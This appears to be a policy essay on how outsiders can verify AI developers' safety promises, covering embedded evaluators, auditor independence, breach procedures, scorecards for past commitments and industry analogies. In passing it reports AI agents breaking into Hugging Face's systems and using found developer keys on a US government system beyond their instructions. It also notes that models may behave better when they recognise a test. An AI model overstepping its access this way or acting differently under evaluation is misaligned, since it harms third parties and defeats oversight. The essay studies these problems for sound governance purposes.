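A company can report on itself quickly and at little expense, but it chooses what to emphasise. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2.

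The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but a rival reading it would have been more confident than Anthropic was. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had only Anthropic's report could not have known how close the judgment about the threshold was.

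### What a visiting auditor can miss

A hired auditor's report is more credible than a company's own, but the auditor usually examines only what the contract covers, at times agreed in advance. Stan noted that the auditors due under the White House accord have no deadline for finishing their work.

Outside testers have often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

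Apollo evaluates models and has been preparing to work inside companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute. An agreement to pace development restricts what happens during and just after training, and by the time a finished model reaches a tester, any breach happened months earlier.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Amodei's September pledge went further than an audit. ABC News reported that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes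 work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic has done much of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

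The first large product of METR's work at Anthropic appeared on 5 November. In it, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this conclusion. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

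No outsider could have produced that estimate from published information alone, and a rival would want to know it before agreeing to slow down. But eleven weeks is much longer than the periods some promises cover. An assessment like METR's could show only afterwards whether Anthropic had waited the promised 14 days before using a new model for research. Checking such a promise in time requires someone with daily access to the records.

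OpenAI acted later than Anthropic and has promised its evaluators less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to do the same as Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. It also called them a first phase, so it may go further. For now, Anthropic's evaluators seem to have much wider access than OpenAI's, and a rival that relied on Altman's promise would have expected more.

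*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that giving evaluators access does not guarantee a useful result. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Without an agreed test, an evaluator who has access can still end up with only a subjective impression.

### Can an evaluator be independent?

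SE Gyges answers no in METR's case because METR has too few staff and is socially close to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

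Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. So money is the smallest problem here. Social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of them know one another. An agreement could require evaluators to disclose close relationships and rotate between companies, but excluding everyone with a friend at a laboratory would leave hardly anybody competent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence, and measures to fix one could make the other worse.

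The power to revoke access is the most serious weakness. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if nobody makes a threat. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors. The nearest equivalent in a voluntary agreement is a rule that makes it a breach for a company to end or narrow an evaluator's access without notice. The company could still restrict access, but it would have to do so openly or break the agreement.

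Who chooses and pays auditors makes a large difference to how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

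Pollution is far easier to measure than the safety of a training run, so rechecking might help less with AI. The other two reforms transfer easily, since the planned Standards Authority could collect the fees and assign auditors itself instead of only certifying the ones companies pick.

### Checking without giving away secrets

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes reported that the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. Both are true, and the difference between vetoing conclusions and removing findings became clear in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

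According to METR, Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help rival companies move faster. This is a respectable reason in an agreement about pacing, since publishing the fastest route to better models would speed everyone up. But a company would also give this reason if it wanted to hide something embarrassing. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it described the important omissions in general terms. This is a real safeguard because it tells readers roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the redacted material themselves.

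To decide whether to keep holding back, a developer needs to know whether a rival has broken a particular promise, but not how the rival's model works. An evaluator could therefore answer a short list of agreed questions with "yes", "no" or "could not determine", and give the technical evidence only to a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy. This would also avoid telling closely matched developers exactly how close they are, since knowing that can encourage them to cut back on safety.

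Having the same evaluator work at several companies, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI, would help because it could apply one standard to all of them. But the evaluator would also know several rivals' secrets, and its staff could carelessly reveal one company's plans to another. Separate teams within the evaluator would reduce both that risk and the antitrust risk of sharing an auditor.

### A procedure for checking

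An agreement should avoid promises whose breach is a matter of opinion. Suppose developers had agreed not to improve their models at more than twice the old rate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges extend above and below the limit, so even after eleven weeks inside the company, nobody could have told whether it had broken the rule.

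An evaluator can look up records of start dates, computing power and access to an AI model. The deadlines below are suggestions, meant to keep the total delay well under the few months that a modeled agreement might last.

| What to watch | Who checks, and how | How soon | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | An evaluator inside the company compares declared runs with computing logs | Before the start, then weekly | An undeclared run, or one above the agreed size |
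| Internal deployment | The same evaluator reads the logs of who, or which AI agent, used each model | Daily | Using a new model for research before the agreed wait ends |
| Incidents | The company reports them, and the evaluator looks for omissions | Within three days | Hiding or delaying a report |
| Test results | An outside auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests | Before wide internal use | Skipping a test, or going ahead after failing one |

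A company breaches the agreement if it conceals an incident. If merely having an incident counted as a breach, companies would look less hard for them, and their rivals would lose the warnings they most need. A measure such as METR's estimate of the rate of progress can be a useful reason to ask questions, but it should not lead to a penalty by itself.

When a check does raise an alarm, members need a fixed routine that leaves room for innocent explanations but does not let a cheat stall:

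1. The evaluator asks the company for an explanation, which is due within two days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, a second evaluator examines different records and reports within ten days.
3. If the second evaluator confirms the breach, all members learn which promise the company broke and when, without the technical details.
4. The others may then suspend the matching precaution for a fixed period, after which everyone returns to the agreement unless there is a new finding. Any penalty for the cheat is a separate matter.
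5. If the second evaluator finds no breach, members learn that too, so that a rumour does not do the damage of a confirmed violation.

Developers would avoid many of these alarms if they explained in advance anything that might look like cheating, as the American sugar refiners routinely did. For example, a developer that moves a large training run to a new data centre could tell the evaluator the week before.

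The procedure relies heavily on the company's own records, and a company determined to cheat could falsify them or train a model elsewhere under another name. An evaluator with the same access as an ordinary employee would probably miss a secret project, because the company would hide it from most employees too. Members should therefore let evaluators compare internal logs with outside evidence, such as chip deliveries, electricity use and bills from cloud providers, since a large training run is difficult to hide from the people who supply its power.

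## Judging how well past agreements were kept

Nobody inside the companies was checking their records against the promises they made in 2023 and 2024, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on published material to judge whether the companies kept their promises. This material is enough for a rough score if the scorer interprets missing evidence carefully.

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

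Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen in four steps:

1. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments themselves. The promise to protect model weights became three questions, about secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.
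2. They collected documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
3. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They gave 1 if a document showed that the company had done what it promised, and 0 if they found no such document.
4. The whole team settled disagreements and published each score with its evidence.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13 per cent. The commitments themselves varied even more:

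| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir full marks for weight protection in its tables but none in its text. Weight protection ranks last with either figure.

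The score at the top of the table is misleading. Many companies earned full marks for labelling because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. That gave each of them 4 points, as many as Apple earned on the whole rubric. Without the labelling questions, the overall average falls to 47 per cent.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. They would have agreed on 50 per cent if each had given credit at random half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgment. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without defining what that meant.

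The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The individual scores support this. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer with staff who work on safety and publish what they do.

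None of these scores shows whether a promise changed what a company did. For instance, all sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell the models.

### What silence does and does not show

A company that scored 0 on a question may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The more likely a company that kept its promise would be to publish evidence of it, the more a lack of published evidence suggests that the promise was broken.

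Suppose that 60 per cent of companies keep a certain promise, and that those that break it publish no evidence of having kept it. A company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws has to advertise the reward, so perhaps 90 per cent of the companies that keep this promise publish proof. If a company publishes nothing, the chance that it kept the promise falls from 60 to 13 per cent. A company that guards its model weights well may not want to describe its defences. If only 20 per cent of such companies publish proof, silence lowers the chance only from 60 to 55 per cent. The low score for rewarding outsiders is therefore probably stronger evidence of broken promises than the even lower score for protecting weights.

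A score of 1 also has a weakness, because it relies on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The researchers were stricter with companies' claims about themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce also got no credit for its rewards for finding security flaws, because it did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

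A future scorecard could give each commitment one of four marks: shown to be kept, shown to be broken, no evidence, or not applicable. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that a security measure exists without publishing the details. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. These reports are easier to check if the commitment has a date and a visible result, like the 2026 White House accord's promise to engage an auditor.

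### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to end research and development on any AI product whose risks they could not reduce. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other companies had joined by February 2025.

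Many missed the deadline. That month, the Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised. Some caught up later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of the twenty that had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, listed six signatories without a published framework: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

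So about 60 per cent had done the easiest part of what they promised, some of them late. METR's count doesn't measure quality, since a vague framework counts as much as a strict one. The promise to stop dangerous work is much harder to score. If a company decides a risk is acceptable and carries on, outsiders usually see only the finished model. To judge that decision, they would need to know what evidence the company had at the time, and whether it had changed its definition of an acceptable risk shortly before.

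### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks a promise if it acts against the text in force at the time, and rewrites the promise if it changes the text before acting. Rivals need to know which happened because a rewrite gives them at least some warning, while a company that breaks its promise may also be hiding what it does.

Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps eight. It weakens the other two a month before they would have become inconvenient, then complies with the new text. At any moment it has kept 100 per cent of the promises in force, but it has kept only 80 per cent of those it originally made. A good scorecard should give both figures, along with the date of each change.

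Anthropic is the best-documented case because it publishes its old policies and a list of changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in less than three years. Some revisions strengthened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Others relaxed its requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to withstand, and it activated that standard the same month. Anthropic argued that the risks did not call for protection against such people. That may be right, but outsiders would have found the argument more credible if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

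### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, divided safeguards into levels, with stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

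On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
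- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The highest level might require security that RAND had called "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

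Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A unilateral promise to pause was therefore always likely to come under pressure.

The problem with this argument is that every developer can use it. Suppose each of six developers adds an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the total only from 5.9 to 4.9 per cent. If they all continue for that reason, the total stays at 5.9 per cent. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company relies heavily on the risks posed by others to justify going ahead, its board and the Trust must approve the decision, and the company must admit when the absolute risk is high.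 These rules make the reasoning more visible, but they do not require the company to stop.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. By the definition above, Anthropic rewrote its promise rather than breaking it. It said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, and it had always called the policy a living document. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to face that situation. A rival that had slowed down because it relied on the promise would have been just as exposed as if Anthropic had broken it.

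The policy also offers little protection against further changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could weaken a promise without giving rivals the advance notice they would need.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its models' safeguards against biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. The result is useful and the test was clear, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded its own work, and the goal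 did not require it to slow down.

### Comparing the competitor clauses

Anthropic partly kept the idea of a pause. An appendix to its policy describes what it will do in certain circumstances that depend on rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for rivals in their frameworks, but differently.

| | What sets off the clause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
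| Anthropic, July 2026 | All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | It will delay as needed until it matches their safety |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own protocols |

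OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the four conditions for relaxing a requirement. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time, understandably, because one careless release could give a careful developer an excuse to relax its own requirements.

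The fourth condition keeps companies from repeatedly citing each other's weaker safeguards to justify lowering their own. Suppose one company's safeguards score 10 out of 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards that score 4. The first company may drop to 5, but the rival cannot then use the same clause to go lower, because the first company's safeguards are still better than its own.

How each clause handles uncertainty about rivals matters even more. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's lapse before it relaxes any safeguards, so it must keep them in place while it is unsure. Anthropic's second clause requires a delay only if the company has "strong evidence" that all its relevant competitors are careful. Without that evidence Anthropic can continue, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. On paper, OpenAI's clause is therefore safer when monitoring is poor, though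 OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic's clause is also fragile because one careless competitor can release Anthropic from its commitment. As in the earlier chain of departures, a single company can lead all the others to drop their restraint.

These texts keep changing. In May 2026, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages serious risks. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

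### Restraint without an agreement

That rewriting came as OpenAI paused part of its model development for two weeks, a step none of its rivals had made it promise to take. The pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring needed about 20 per cent more computing power.

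A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Some had found and used developers' keys for a Department of Education system, though they collected only public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. In late September the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

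The two pauses add up to less than four weeks, but frontier developers are only months apart, so pausing was a real sacrifice. The pauses are also evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no developer would stop alone. OpenAI most likely paused because it would have borne much of the harm from another incident itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials. Developers in the compliance zone of the race model act safely for the same reason. This motive gives no assurance that a developer would pause over a danger that would mainly harm other people, or one that had not yet caused a public incident.

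OpenAI's own pledge may also have helped. Since 2025, its framework has required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches the Critical level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not having worked out what those safeguards would be. When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI had to work out many of them in a hurry. Even unfinished, the pledge may have given people inside the company a reason to stop, but outsiders cannot tell how much difference it made.

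Anthropic's conduct in November would have been just as hard to predict from its written policy. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, it delayed training and releases, as described earlier, and restricted its own staff's use of a frontier model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. But Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

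So a company can weaken its promises and behave more cautiously in the same year. Rivals benefit from the caution while it lasts, but they cannot rely on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and can choose when to restart, and neither had to explain its decision to the other. An agreement could let rivals rely on such pauses by specifying in advance which kinds of incident require one and who decides when it ends.

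OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published three days before training resumed, argued that developers "should be required" to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a scorer should not yet count them as a promise.

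### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

AI developers' safety promises are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, but older industries have decades of records. In 1984, a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to accept.

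Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic chemical releases that federal law required plants to report. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more for their size and sector were also more likely to belong.

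The whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, so members could point to falling emissions and credit the programme. Only the comparison with non-members showed that this was unjustified. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. The association had no outside inspections in those years and did not expel members for failing to follow the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what the codes required.

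Later research found more mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds. The difference fits the idea that voluntary programmes work best where companies have their own reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

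This comparison carries over to AI fairly well. Frontier developers also benefit from one another's reputations, and they have mostly faced no penalties for breaking their promises. They may keep promises to prevent embarrassing security failures much better than promises to reduce a small risk to everyone else. But pollution builds up year after year, while the worst AI disaster might happen only once, so researchers could not wait for ten years of data. Researchers also have no AI equivalent of the toxic release figures. The incident reports that California's SB 53 requires could be a start, if officials publish enough detail to compare companies.

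### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies built a much stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams that included engineers from other companies visited each plant about every two years, watched people work, and gave the plant a rating from 1 to 5. The institute kept the ratings confidential but shared them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant was badly run had to face peers who knew its rating.

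The record looks impressive. In 2010 James Ellis, then the institute's head, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. Plants had also become far more productive, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen sharply.

Those figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from peer review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after the same accident. Every operator also joined the institute, so the nuclear industry, unlike the chemical industry, had no non-members to compare with members. Ellis also had an interest in presenting his organisation well.

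It is clearer that the institute did not work alone. The industry's mutual insurer used its ratings to set premiums, so poor ratings cost money, and the government could close a plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding operators asleep in the control room. The institute then sent the owner's leaders a scathing letter about their management, and the company's top two executives soon left. The institute's criticism carried much more weight once the regulator had acted.

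| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | INPO | AI promises of 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Mostly the companies themselves | Engineers from other companies | Mostly the companies themselves |
| What a poor performer risked | Little | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, closure by the regulator | Mainly its reputation |
| Did members compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Could outsiders measure results? | Yes, from legally required reports | Partly | Hardly |

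The third row shows the biggest obstacle to copying INPO. In INPO's early decades, most nuclear operators were local monopolies and state officials set their prices, so an operator lost almost nothing by helping another run its reactor safely. Helping also protected the operator itself, because a second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. AI developers are also somewhat exposed to one another's failures, as the reaction to the Hugging Face incident showed, but a developer that reveals how it trains its models could lose its lead.

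INPO was also much larger, with several hundred people assessing a technology that changed slowly, while METR's team at Anthropic has six. A comparable body for AI would need many more experts, and those on loan from one developer could not freely inspect another's unreleased work. The body could still begin with incidents, security and emergency procedures, where developers can share information without revealing as much.

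Developers could copy the link to insurance even before any regulator has the power to close a laboratory. An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer's evaluators found that it had ignored its own safety procedures. But insurers price only the losses they might have to pay for. Premiums could therefore make developers more careful about hacking and stolen data, but they would barely reflect the risk of a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate.
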